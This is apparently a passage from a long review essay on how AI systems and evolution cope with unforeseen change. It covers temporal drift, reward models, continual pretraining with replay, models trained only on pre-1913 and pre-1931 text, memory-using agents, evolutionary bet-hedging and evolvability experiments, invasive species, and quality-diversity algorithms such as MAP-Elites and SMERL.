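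Developers often average test results over many years too, so the guarantee from a held-out test set holds only for that mixture of past years. Thomas and colleagues evaluated 19 open models on 12 datasets with dated questions. A model's score on the latest year predicted its score on the next year with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. With monthly data, time-series forecasts were more accurate still. Forecasts from past scores are useful for gradual drift, but they can't predict a break that has not begun to affect those scores.

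Models can also confuse periods they know about. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) asked models sequences of questions about a past period, and their most common error was to start giving present-day answers.

### Rewards learned from past preferences

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the scores predict the comparisons:

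$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If the reward model scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, it predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to give answers with high scores. This adds a second fixed dataset, a record of people's past judgments.

Lehman and colleagues worry that a reward model may fail to recognize a wholly new kind of correct answer. Developers want reinforcement learning to discover solutions that people haven't thought of, but such solutions may not resemble any in the comparisons used to train the reward model. For example, a language model might propose a sound treatment for the new fungus's poison that is unlike any treatment people have rated. Its score would then depend on how the reward model happens to generalize. In 2025, Lehman and colleagues suggested testing this by adding unusual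 but objectively correct answers to a benchmark for reward models. Published results of such a test are hard to find.

There is better evidence of the opposite error, in which a reward model scores wrong answers too highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. In one case, a long, wrong answer to a mathematics problem scored higher than 99.8% of all answers, apparently because it looked carefully reasoned. The paper proposes lowering the scores of answers that are unlike the reward model's training data. This worked here, but it increases the risk of underrating correct answers that are unfamiliar, because the penalty depends on how unfamiliar an answer is and not on whether it is right.

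The difficulty is smaller where a computer can check the result. Many developers now also use verifiable rewards, for example by running a model's code against tests. A correct solution passes even if it looks strange. But someone still has to write the tests, and no such test exists for advice about an unknown poison.

### Updating a model month by month

Developers can keep a model current by retraining it from scratch on old and new text together. Continuing to train the old model on new text takes less compute, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Replay reduces forgetting by mixing older documents in with the new ones.

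*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested these options on 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024, in more than 150 experiments with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model first trained on 110 billion tokens from the May 2013 release, then received the later releases one at a time, in date order. In the larger runs, the monthly budget was about 2.9 billion tokens.

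One form of replay used half of this budget on the newest dump and divided the rest equally among all earlier ones. Another divided the budget equally among all dumps to date, so by the last month the newest dump supplied only about 26 million tokens. Li and colleagues compared both with a series of seven models, retrained from scratch about every two years.

The table gives results for the larger runs with 3-billion-parameter models, converted to percentages. It shows how much higher each method's perplexity was than that of a model retrained on all dumps in July 2024. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. Unless a row is marked otherwise, the test material is about as old as the model's newest training data.

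| Test material | No replay | Half replay | Equal share for every dump | Retraining every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, same month | −1.1% | +0.7% | +4.5% | +3.8% |
| Web text, earlier months | +8.5% | +0.7% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Web text, later months | +15.6% | +16.3% | +17.8% | +17.7% |
| Mathematics answers | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% | −2.8% |
| NumPy documentation | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% | +0.8% |
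| Stack Overflow answers | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% | +5.8% |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% | +5.9% |

Without replay, models forgot much of the older web text, and half replay nearly eliminated the loss. The best overall method combined half replay with a learning rate whose peak fell from month to month. On general web text it matched the retrained series while using 440 billion training tokens instead of 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times less compute. Those totals cover the whole series, and the final updated model was trained on twice as many tokens as the final retrained one.

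Replaying older dumps helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a numerical library whose first version dates from 1995, because those dumps contain much of what is still useful about them. It hurt on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and on PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016. Pages from before 2016 can't explain PyTorch, so replaying them uses up training tokens without teaching the model about it. PyTorch is a modest example of something new appearing during training, and the model trained without replay learned it best.

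Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* that remembering helps when the future is closely related to the past, but otherwise can use up capacity without any benefit. A developer who sets one replay rate for the whole web is therefore guessing how fast every subject will change.

The row for later months is the most relevant to unforeseen change. Models trained with each of the four methods had a perplexity 16% to 18% higher on future text than a model that had already trained on that text. Replay and retraining help keep a model up to date, but neither made it noticeably better at predicting text from months it had not seen.

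### Deciding what to replay

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that replay stabilizes learning by letting the network train towards a stationary mixture of everything it has seen so far, even if the incoming data keeps changing. This restores the assumption of a fixed distribution, which each new batch breaks. In experiments that taught models several languages one after another, filling a quarter of each batch with old examples was a better use of compute than making the model larger, but filling half was not.

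Researchers in 2026 tried to choose old examples for replay more carefully. *When to Review* (2026) borrows spaced repetition from human study, so the model sees a document again sooner if it predicts that document badly. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text the model generates can replace real pretraining data for replay, which helps when the original data are unavailable.

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores old and new documents and fills each training batch with the highest-scoring ones. A new document's score is the model's current loss on it minus the loss of a specialist model already trained on the new material, which measures how much the model still has to learn. An old document's score is the current loss minus the original model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten. When a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on legal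 text, this reduced forgetting by 43% compared with a fixed 10% replay rate, for the same amount of legal learning. The method needs extra compute because developers must first train the specialist and then score more documents than they use.

However, a rise in loss is not always a fault. After a model learns of the toxicologists' discovery, it may become worse at predicting old pages that call the mushroom edible. *Replay on Demand* would count this as forgetting and bring those pages back into training. The model can predict both the old pages and the new ones well only if it can tell which are older.

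Replay is sometimes unplanned. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models on web pages collected after the models' cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five also improved on questions about earlier news. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new dumps had never appeared in an earlier one, so the models were being trained again on much of the old web.

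Individual answers changed considerably more than the averages show. On true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, one 7-billion-parameter model went from wrong to right on 26.0% of its answers and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Models that had trained on more tokens per parameter tended to learn less from the new pages, with one exception. A comparison of six models can't establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that very thorough training on past data may make a model harder to change.

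### Models that stop at 1913 and 1930

Nobody can yet test a current model on the inventions of the 2060s, but researchers can train a model only on old text and test it on what came later. Telling a modern model to pretend it is in the past does not reliably remove its later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments*.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, April 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same architecture and amount of compute. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on text written between 1700 and 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes models with later cutoffs, with a checkpoint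 for every year from 1999 to 2024.

Both teams measured how surprising later events were to their models. The measure is bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

If surprise at a 100-byte description rises from 1 to 1.2 bits per byte, the model assigns the description a probability about a million times lower. Levine and colleagues measured surprise at nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. It rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. TypewriterLM showed a similar rise around 1913 on 2,344 events. A modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat across the same events, so the later descriptions were not simply harder to predict.

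These curves show that the cutoffs have an effect, but they don't separate new facts from new kinds of thing. A new fact, such as an unfamiliar president's name, adds to the surprise, and so does a new kind of thing, such as a spacecraft. Changes in vocabulary and style may too.

Some later text also entered the training data. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War. Library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so TypewriterLM's filter let in volumes printed long after 1913. Luo and colleagues traced answers about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to such volumes. When they asked about specific events after the cutoffs, at most 0.9% of a model's answers showed knowledge of the event, even by a lenient standard. But by the same standard, their own best model could describe only about 20% of earlier events, so the low rate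 partly reflects weak recall.

Post-training can also introduce present-day preferences into a model from another period, if a modern model judges its answers. In one small example, Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie began to write in listicles.

In the most direct test of how models handle a kind of thing absent from their training text, Levine and colleagues asked models trained on text from before 1931 to write Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They gave the models a few example programs and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models trained on old text did far worse than modern ones, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five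 places forward, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

To produce that answer, the model had to apply the idea of an inverse operation, which was common long before 1930, in a notation that did not exist then. So a frozen model can make some use of a new kind of thing if someone shows it examples. Because the models are small by current standards and learned from badly scanned text, their poor results don't establish a limit on what larger models can do.

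### Adapting with frozen weights

The Python test used in-context learning, one of several ways for a system to adapt after training.

| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The text in the model's input | Until that text leaves the input |
| Retrieval | Documents that a search adds to the input | As long as someone maintains the collection |
| Written memory | Notes that the system saves and rereads | Until someone deletes the notes |
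| Test-time training | Some weights, or another internal state | For one input or longer, depending on the design |

Retrieval works well for new facts. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) stores each fact with a subject, a relation, an object and a time, so that a system can pick the fact that was true on the relevant date. If toxicologists publish a discovery today, a model with a training cutoff two years ago can read about it tomorrow. But someone must have written the document, and the system must search for it. When a doctor sees the first patient poisoned by a new fungus, retrieval can help only by finding similar cases.

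Written memory lets a system learn from its own experience. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected coding assistants to a simulated island whose rules the assistants did not know. In the main experiment, 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours there without an assigned task. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, but files of notes survived. One agent discovered the island's odd rule that throwing a rock hard enough created new blocks, tested it repeatedly and wrote it down.

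Cloos and colleagues then set tasks such as building the tallest possible tower in a limited time. Experienced agents generally did better than new ones. The agents' weights never changed, and deleting their notes on a technique impaired the task that needed it, which shows that they had learned through their notes. Some agents also found an effective technique that the island's designers did not know was possible.

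This is real adaptation to something the designers had not foreseen, and it goes further than the Python test because the agents found their own examples. But an agent that stepped off the island's edge reappeared at its starting point, so no experiment could end its exploration. Notes can also preserve mistakes. Agents rarely deleted anything, and performance improved when Cloos and colleagues removed a false belief from one agent's file.

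Test-time training changes the model during use. In their August 2026 survey, *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from searching longer for an answer, which may solve the current problem but usually leaves the system unchanged. They describe research shifting from changing a model's weights to changing the software around it, including long-term memory and libraries of reusable skills.

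Products seem to follow the same pattern. Developers revise deployed models in successive versions, and search and saved notes supply newer information between versions. The developers of Cursor Tab, a programming aid, update its model frequently, but they still run the updates themselves. Public sources do not show that any leading general-purpose assistant of late 2026 permanently changes its own weights as people use it, although a company could do this without announcing it.

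### How much novelty is interpolation?

A defender of current training can reply that a model with broad enough data seldom encounters anything truly new. Most novelties combine familiar parts, so the model can handle them by interpolating between known cases. A model trained on texts about fungal toxins, timber imports and kidney failure can give useful advice about a new fungus that arrives in imported timber and produces a toxin that causes kidney failure.

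Lehman and colleagues call it an incredible discovery that interpolation between abstract ideas seems to account for so much of language-based behaviour, and they think many everyday uses may not require robustness to Knightian uncertainty. They also note that models are trained on text about unknown unknowns, including Knight's own work, and might handle them better if prompted to consider them. Reasoning might help too, but they doubt it is enough, because a system can reason carefully from a list of possibilities that omits the important one.

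Modern models are much better at Python than old ones because the web contains Python, so broad training data can make an unknown kind of thing familiar. For the same reason, success on familiar material is weak evidence of how a model will do on unfamiliar material. Even a change of style can affect accuracy. Luo and colleagues tested models on choosing sensible continuations of everyday scenes, then on similar scenes rewritten in the style of around 1800, with biscuits baking at the hearth instead of cookies. The accuracy of a modern 4-billion-parameter model fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%. The modern model was small, and larger ones may lose less accuracy.

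Even a reasonable estimate from similar cases can be a poor guide to action when a mistake could be fatal, as when deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar mushroom.

Lehman and colleagues therefore want systems that recognize such situations, adapt while in use, and get better at both over a lifetime of new problems. The island agents did some of this, since they tested their surroundings and kept what they learned. But their notes recorded facts and techniques for one island, so the underlying model was no better at exploring the next island unless the notes also contained lessons that applied there.

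## How evolution copes with unforeseen change

Lehman and colleagues treat evolution as proof that a process without foresight can cope with unforeseen change. Their main example is the zebra mussel, which ships carried in their ballast tanks from Europe to the Great Lakes of North America in the late 1980s. The mussels spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes, although none of their ancestors had lived in those lakes.

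### Four conditions

Lehman and colleagues attribute this robustness to four conditions:

- **An open-ended search space.** Genomes can encode an enormous range of organisms, and mutation can alter any part of how an organism grows, senses or learns.
- **Continual diversification.** Organisms can escape competitors and predators by living differently, so new ways of living keep appearing. Lehman and colleagues call each one an implicit bet on the future.
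- **Organisms that create new situations for one another.** Tall trees, for example, gave giraffes a new source of food.
- **Persistence as the filter.** A lineage, meaning a line of ancestors and descendants, dies out if it can't last through the changes it meets. There is no time limit, so a lineage can fail after one generation or after 100 million years.

The conditions depend on each other. For example, beetles that feed on one kind of mushroom might vary slightly in what they can digest. The mushroom then evolves a toxin. Most of the beetles die, but a few happen to have an enzyme that breaks the toxin down, and their descendants take over. Some of these later evolve a way to store the toxin, which makes them poisonous to birds, so the birds now face something new. If the beetles had all been alike, the toxin might have killed every one. If their genes could change only their size and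 colour, no beetle would ever have had the enzyme. And if the mushroom had never changed, the beetles that could cope with a toxin would not have been selected.

### Genomes as conjectures

Lehman and colleagues compare this process to science as the philosopher Karl Popper described it. Popper held that scientists can never prove a theory but can refute it by finding a test it fails. They treat a genome as a conjecture about how an organism and its descendants can last. Extinction refutes the conjecture, but survival never proves it, because a new competitor may appear next year.

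The comparison has limits. A volcano can wipe out a lineage that would have done well almost anywhere else, and Lehman and colleagues accept that evolution removes unlucky lineages along with poorly adapted ones. Scientists can also work out why a theory failed and use what they learn in the next one, whereas an extinct lineage passes nothing on.

Theories last longer if scientists can extend them to new questions, as they have with Darwin's. The biological counterpart is evolvability, a lineage's capacity to generate useful variation. Lehman and colleagues give the example of people born with six working fingers on each hand. A mutation can produce a whole extra finger because human development already includes a way of building fingers. Other changes are much harder to evolve. Insects' external skeletons, for example, limit how large their descendants can become.

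It is less obvious how evolvability itself could evolve, since natural selection favours whatever helps now. One answer is that selection also acts on whole lineages. Those that can't change die out, and more evolvable ones take their place.

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, tested this in a three-year experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Each lineage had to switch back and forth, by mutation, between a form that makes no cellulose and one that makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of its liquid. A lineage had three or six days for each switch, and if it failed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. They ran four groups of eight lineages.

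In one group, the winning lineage evolved a hypermutable spot in a gene that controls cellulose. The mutation rate there became about 10,000 times higher. Copying errors at this spot added or removed repeats of a seven-letter DNA sequence, which turned the gene off or on. As these mutations took over, the share of lineages failing at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. Two other groups evolved mutation rates more than 300 times higher across the whole genome, and the fourth group died out.

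The experiment shows that selection among lineages can make useful mutations more likely without any foresight. But it depended on the same two challenges recurring. Barnett and colleagues call their setup contrived, though they think disease-causing bacteria face something similar when they repeatedly have to evade immune systems.

### The arithmetic of bet-hedging

A lineage can also cope with change through bet-hedging, which lowers its average growth but makes its losses smaller. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) defines a bet-hedger as a strategy that reproduces less on average than its rival but outcompetes it because its reproduction varies less.

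Consider four kinds of plant in a place where wet and dry years are equally common. The table shows how much each population multiplies.

| Strategy | Wet year | Dry year | Yearly average | One wet and one dry year | Ten of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-year specialist | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Dry-year specialist | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| Generalist | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
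| Half of each specialist's seeds | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 6.6 |

The wet-year specialist has the highest yearly average. But growth multiplies from year to year, as it did for the agent that staked all its money in every round. After 20 years, the specialist has shrunk to about 0.6% of its original size (0.6¹⁰), while the generalist has roughly doubled. If each year is wet or dry at random, the specialist's average size after 20 years is 16 times the original (1.15²⁰), but only because a few very lucky populations become enormous.

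The last row shows a plant that makes half its seeds for wet years and half for dry ones. Either type would die out if it produced only seeds like itself. By producing both every year, the plant grows in both wet and dry years and does better than the generalist.

Bacteria do something similar. In a fast-growing population of genetically identical *E. coli*, about one cell in a million stops growing, according to the review *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*. These "persister" cells can survive an antibiotic that kills the others and then start a new population. Their descendants produce persisters at the same low rate, so they aren't a resistant strain.

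There is less evidence for animals. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that individual fruit flies differ strikingly in the temperature and light they prefer. They used real weather records to model how flies with different temperature preferences would survive and breed, and concluded that bet-hedging may explain the differences. They also wrote that evidence for bet-hedging was scarce.

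Bet-hedging doesn't always help. In simulations for *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, populations did best with no variation when the environment fluctuated very fast, because matching average conditions was then best for every individual. Small fluctuations also favoured little variation.

The right hedge therefore depends on how the environment varies. If *p* is the share of wet years, the wet-year specialist outgrows the generalist in the long run when

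$$2.0^{\,p}\times 0.3^{\,1-p} > 1.2^{\,p}\times 0.9^{\,1-p}$$

which is true when *p* is above about 68%. Selection can favour the better strategy without anyone calculating *p*, but only because wet and dry years keep recurring. In Knight's terms, this is risk. The table has no column for a new root disease, which might kill every generalist and spare both specialists.

### Changes that have never happened before

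*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) uses evolving computer programs to distinguish preparation for familiar changes from preparation for new ones. The programs run in Avida, a system in which they copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Programs that perform certain logical operations receive more computing time, so they copy themselves faster. The experiment had two environments, each rewarding different operations and penalizing those rewarded in the other. Some populations stayed in one environment for about 30,000 generations, and others switched between the two every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average.

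The researchers first kept the mutation rate fixed, at about one mutation for every ten offspring. They took the most common program from each population and made every version of it that differed by one or two instructions, more than three million per program. For programs that had switched environments every 30 generations, a median of about 45,800 of these versions were perfectly adapted to the other environment. The median was one for programs that had evolved only in the first environment, so past changes had made the next switch easier.

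This memory didn't help the programs with new tasks. When Kumawat and colleagues moved them to an environment with 127 new tasks and let them evolve for another 30,000 generations, programs with different histories did about equally well.

The results were different when mutation rates could evolve too. In an unchanging environment, the rate fell by more than 99%, but in populations whose environment switched every 30 generations, it stayed close to its starting value. Descendants of those populations mastered a median of 42 new tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original program and 18 for descendants of populations whose environment switched every 3 generations. Giving the evolved mutation rates to programs from the fixed-rate experiment reproduced the differences, which is good evidence that the rates caused them.

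A high mutation rate, like an aircraft's spare fuel, helps with many problems that nobody has listed, but most mutations are useless or harmful. An earlier Avida study, *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), found that about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation worked best in the long run, while the lowest rate tested was best for the first 50 generations. Natural selection did not produce the best long-run rate. Kumawat and colleagues think that environments that change at the right speed can overcome this problem.

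But their new environment was new only in a limited sense. The existing instructions could express the computations in all 127 tasks, so the programs faced new examples of a familiar kind of problem. The programs also couldn't sense their surroundings, and the researchers had designed the two original environments so that no generalist could do well in both.

Experiments with living organisms give mixed results. *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments* cites a study in which fruit flies that had adapted to two alternating stresses did better in a new polluted environment than flies that had adapted to only one. But *Rapid evolutionary adaptation to elevated salt concentrations in pathogenic freshwater bacteria* reports that changing salt levels did not produce generalists. In *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments*, Cooper and Lenski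 (2010) grew 42 populations for 2,000 generations on different supplies of sugar and found that fluctuating supplies made populations with the same history diverge. This fits the idea of diversification, in which change may leave a more varied set of populations to face the unknown even if it doesn't prepare any one of them.

### The mussel and the failures nobody recorded

The zebra mussel is famous because it succeeded. Any estimate of how well evolution prepares organisms for new places must also count the species that arrived somewhere new and died out.

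Ecologists have argued for decades about what share of introduced species establish lasting populations. Under the "tens rule", which is based on species brought to Britain, about 10% do, and about 10% of those become pests. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds worldwide had established themselves. In a 2012 literature review, Jeschke and colleagues ranked the tens rule among the less well supported ideas about invasions.

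Unrecorded failures may explain part of the gap. Suppose people introduce 100 species and 10 establish themselves. If the records include all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures, the success rate looks like 50%. *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff, 2012) compared records of introduced birds with those in an earlier study and concluded that unreported failures inflate the estimates. This weakens the case against the tens rule but doesn't show that 10% is correct.

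The number of individuals released also matters. The original rule made an exception for insects and other organisms released to control weeds, 61% of which established themselves. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* attributes this partly to people deliberately releasing them in large numbers. Jeschke had no worldwide data on how many animals people had released, so his percentages can't distinguish species that succeeded because they were robust from those that succeeded because people kept importing them.

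An invader's success may also depend more on its new home than on the invader itself. The 2012 review found better support for explanations based on how invaders interact with their new surroundings, for example that they leave their natural enemies behind. A mussel without its usual predators and parasites may have an easier life than it did before.

Saarinen, Lindström and Ketola (2019), in *Invasion triple trouble*, tested whether bacteria that evolved in fluctuating temperatures are better invaders. They used bacteria that had evolved for 79 days, either at a constant 30°C or at temperatures that moved between 20°C and 40°C every few hours. They then added one species, *Serratia marcescens*, to communities of three others. After three days at a constant temperature, the invader made up about 7% of the bacteria. Under fluctuating temperatures, its share was 12% in communities that had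 evolved with fluctuations and 40% in communities that had evolved at a constant temperature. The invader's own evolutionary history mattered only later, and only in some combinations. The experiment covered one invading species over a short period, but its results go against the simple idea that evolving in varied conditions produces organisms that can thrive anywhere.

Lehman and colleagues can reply that they only need to show such robustness is possible. Even a 10% success rate would do that, since nobody prepared these species for their new habitats. But the rate matters to anyone who wants to copy the method, because a mushroom app that worked in only one new forest out of ten would be dangerous in the other nine.

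### Organisms, lineages and the whole process

The success rate also depends on whether one counts individuals, species or life as a whole. A species can establish itself even if most of the individuals that arrive soon die, and life can continue even if most species die out.

A simple calculation shows how a robust collection can consist of fragile parts. Suppose an unforeseen disaster leaves each of *n* lineages with a chance *q* of surviving, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

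$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each lineage has a *q* = 5% chance of surviving, a single lineage will probably die out, but 50 lineages have a 92% chance of leaving at least one survivor. Nobody needs to know what the disaster is or which lineage will survive it. However, the lineages must differ in ways that affect their survival. If they are all copies that survive or die together, the chance is still 5%.

What is good for an individual can also be bad for its lineage. Barnett's *Evolving evolvability via lineage selection* describes evolution as a game in which the object is to keep playing. In one of the *Pseudomonas* experiments, 32 lineages had to switch forms every 24 hours. Most made the first switch by losing a copy of the repeated DNA sequence. This gave their cells the right form for that day, but all of these lineages failed the next switch. The lineages that lasted had gained copies instead,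 which made later switches easier.

Lehman and colleagues' boldest claim about evolution as a whole is that it would probably continue even after a full-scale nuclear war. That may be true, but the survival of some bacteria would not help the species that died out. Similarly, someone who uses a single machine needs that machine to work, and gains little if a different design would have coped.

They answer that evolution also builds general defences into individuals. Mice are afraid of open spaces, where predators can easily catch them. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones. An animal can follow such rules without identifying a new predator. The rules cause many false alarms, but this is tolerable because a missed threat can be fatal. They only help when new dangers resemble old ones in some way, such as being large and moving, so they don't protect a toad from a new poison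 in its pond.

The immune system goes further by diversifying and filtering cells inside a single body. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, explain that it recombines DNA semi-randomly to produce a wide variety of cells, then multiplies those that recognize an invading substance. It can therefore learn to recognize something that neither the individual nor any ancestor has encountered. This makes the individual itself robust, and it is mostly cells that die. But the immune system needs enough time to multiply the right cells before the infection kills the individual.

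Hamidi and Deacon agree with Lehman and colleagues that this kind of open-ended search is how organisms deal with unknown unknowns. They add that evolution can't be the whole explanation, because it needs things that already copy themselves with variation, and those rarely arise spontaneously.

### Does past survival predict future survival?

The filter is useful for prediction only if lineages that have survived so far are more likely to survive in future. For this assumption, Lehman and colleagues rely on the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. They apply it only to adaptable solutions.

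The effect can appear even if no lineage ever becomes more robust. Suppose half of all new lineages are fragile, with a 10% chance of dying out in any million years, and the other half are sturdy, with a 1% chance. The average risk among new lineages is 5.5%. After 50 million years, about 61% of the sturdy lineages remain, but just 0.5% of the fragile ones. More than 99% of the survivors are sturdy, and the survivors' average risk is 1.1%. If all lineages had faced the same risk from the start, a lineage's age would not help predict its risk of dying out.

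The fossil record doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. Biologists commonly estimate that more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that, among similar organisms, old groups die out about as often as young ones, which would mean there is little or no Lindy effect. Later researchers have disputed his claim.

Lehman and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to judge from a lineage's age whether it will last. They use the coelacanth, a fish whose lineage has lasted 400 million years, as an example of persistence. But trilobites flourished for over 200 million years before they declined and died out, partly because early jawed fish hunted them. An observer 200 million years into each group's history would have seen much the same record of survival.

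The calculation with sturdy and fragile lineages also assumes a stationary world, in which each lineage's risk stays the same. A lineage's long survival shows that it can handle the troubles it has met, but this is good evidence about new troubles only if they are similar enough to the old ones. The zebra mussel outcompeted native species that had survived in the Great Lakes far longer than it had.

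Lehman and colleagues don't claim certainty, and their word "adaptable" excludes lineages that lasted only because little changed around them. But biologists would need to measure a lineage's adaptability before it meets its next challenge, and Kumawat and colleagues' results show how difficult that is. Their best-prepared programs adapted to a familiar change almost at once, but had no advantage on the new tasks when mutation rates were fixed.

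## Algorithms that diversify and filter

Several existing algorithms do part of what Lehman and colleagues admire in evolution. A full diversify-and-filter algorithm would repeat five steps:

1. Make altered copies of existing solutions.
2. Keep copies that differ from the rest, even if they aren't the best so far.
3. Expose them all to challenges that arose after they did.
4. Discard those that fail.
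5. Start again from the survivors.

Ordinary evolutionary algorithms leave out the second and third steps. They score every candidate on one fixed problem and copy the high scorers. Suppose one of 100 robot controllers scores better than the others, so it and its descendants leave 10% more copies in each generation. After 100 generations, its descendants make up 99% of the population, leaving little variety to select from when the problem changes. Lehman and colleagues say that most evolutionary algorithms converge quickly in this way and so aren't examples of what they propose.

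Hamidi and Deacon describe three ways to prevent this. With niching, candidates compete only against similar ones. With coevolution, the problems change along with the solutions. A minimal criterion replaces the ranking with a threshold, and every candidate that meets it may reproduce.

### A robot with 13,000 ways to walk

Quality-diversity algorithms use niching to find many solutions that are good and different from each other. A widely used one, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into the cells of a grid and stores the best solution found so far for each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it slightly and measures the result. The new solution goes into the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse one. For a walking robot, a faster gait that depends on the left middle leg therefore doesn't replace a slow gait that hardly uses that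 leg, since the two belong in different cells.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this method to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. They described each gait by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five levels per leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm simulated millions of gaits for an undamaged robot and filled about 13,000 cells.

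When the real robot detected that it had slowed down, it tried a promising gait from the grid and measured its speed. If the gait was slow, the robot also lowered its predictions for similar gaits, so one test could rule out many of them. It stopped searching once it found a gait whose measured speed exceeded 90% of the highest speed it still predicted for any gait. The table compares median speeds, in metres per second, with those of a standard gait designed by hand.

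| Condition | Standard gait | After trying stored gaits |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With a damaged leg, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find a working gait. Searching directly through the 36 numbers that define a gait did not find one, so the stored variety of gaits was essential.

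The robot had no list of possible injuries and never worked out what was wrong with it. Its designers still chose speed as the measure of success and leg contact as the way to tell gaits apart. But when Cully and colleagues instead told gaits apart by six measures picked at random from a list of 63, the results were similar, which suggests that designers don't have to guess exactly which differences will matter. This is good evidence that varied solutions can help with an injury that nobody prepared for. The method works only if one of the stored gaits still suits the injured robot, and none would help a robot that had to swim. It also filters only once, since the surviving gait doesn't produce new ones.

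### Several solutions to one task

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, SMERL, trains several policies for the same task and rewards them for being different, but only if they are also good. If *z* is the number of the policy and *s* the state it has reached, the reward is

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon]\,\big(\ln q(z\mid s) - \ln p(z)\big)$$

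Here *r* is the ordinary reward, α is the weight of the bonus, and *q* is a second network's estimate of which policy would have reached this state. The bonus applies only when the policy's total return *R* is within ε of the best known return *R*\*. With five equally likely policies, a policy gets a bonus of ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.5, before weighting, for reaching a state that the second network attributes to it with 90% confidence, and no bonus if the network considers all five equally likely to have reached that state.

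In tests of SMERL, simulated robots trained in a single unchanging environment and then faced obstacles, a push on a joint or switched-off motors. Each robot tried its five policies once and kept the best. SMERL did at least as well as ordinary training with one policy or five. In one running task, the policy with the worst training score (−133, while the others scored between −72 and −87) was the best of the five under a push of 500 units, scoring −284 against −528 for the runner-up. Nothing in ordinary training would have favoured keeping it. At 900 units, all five did very badly.

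The theory behind SMERL explains this limit, because it covers only changes after which the best behaviour was already nearly the best in training. A mushroom robot that knows five routes can cope when a tree falls across one of them, but not when every route requires a skill it never learned.

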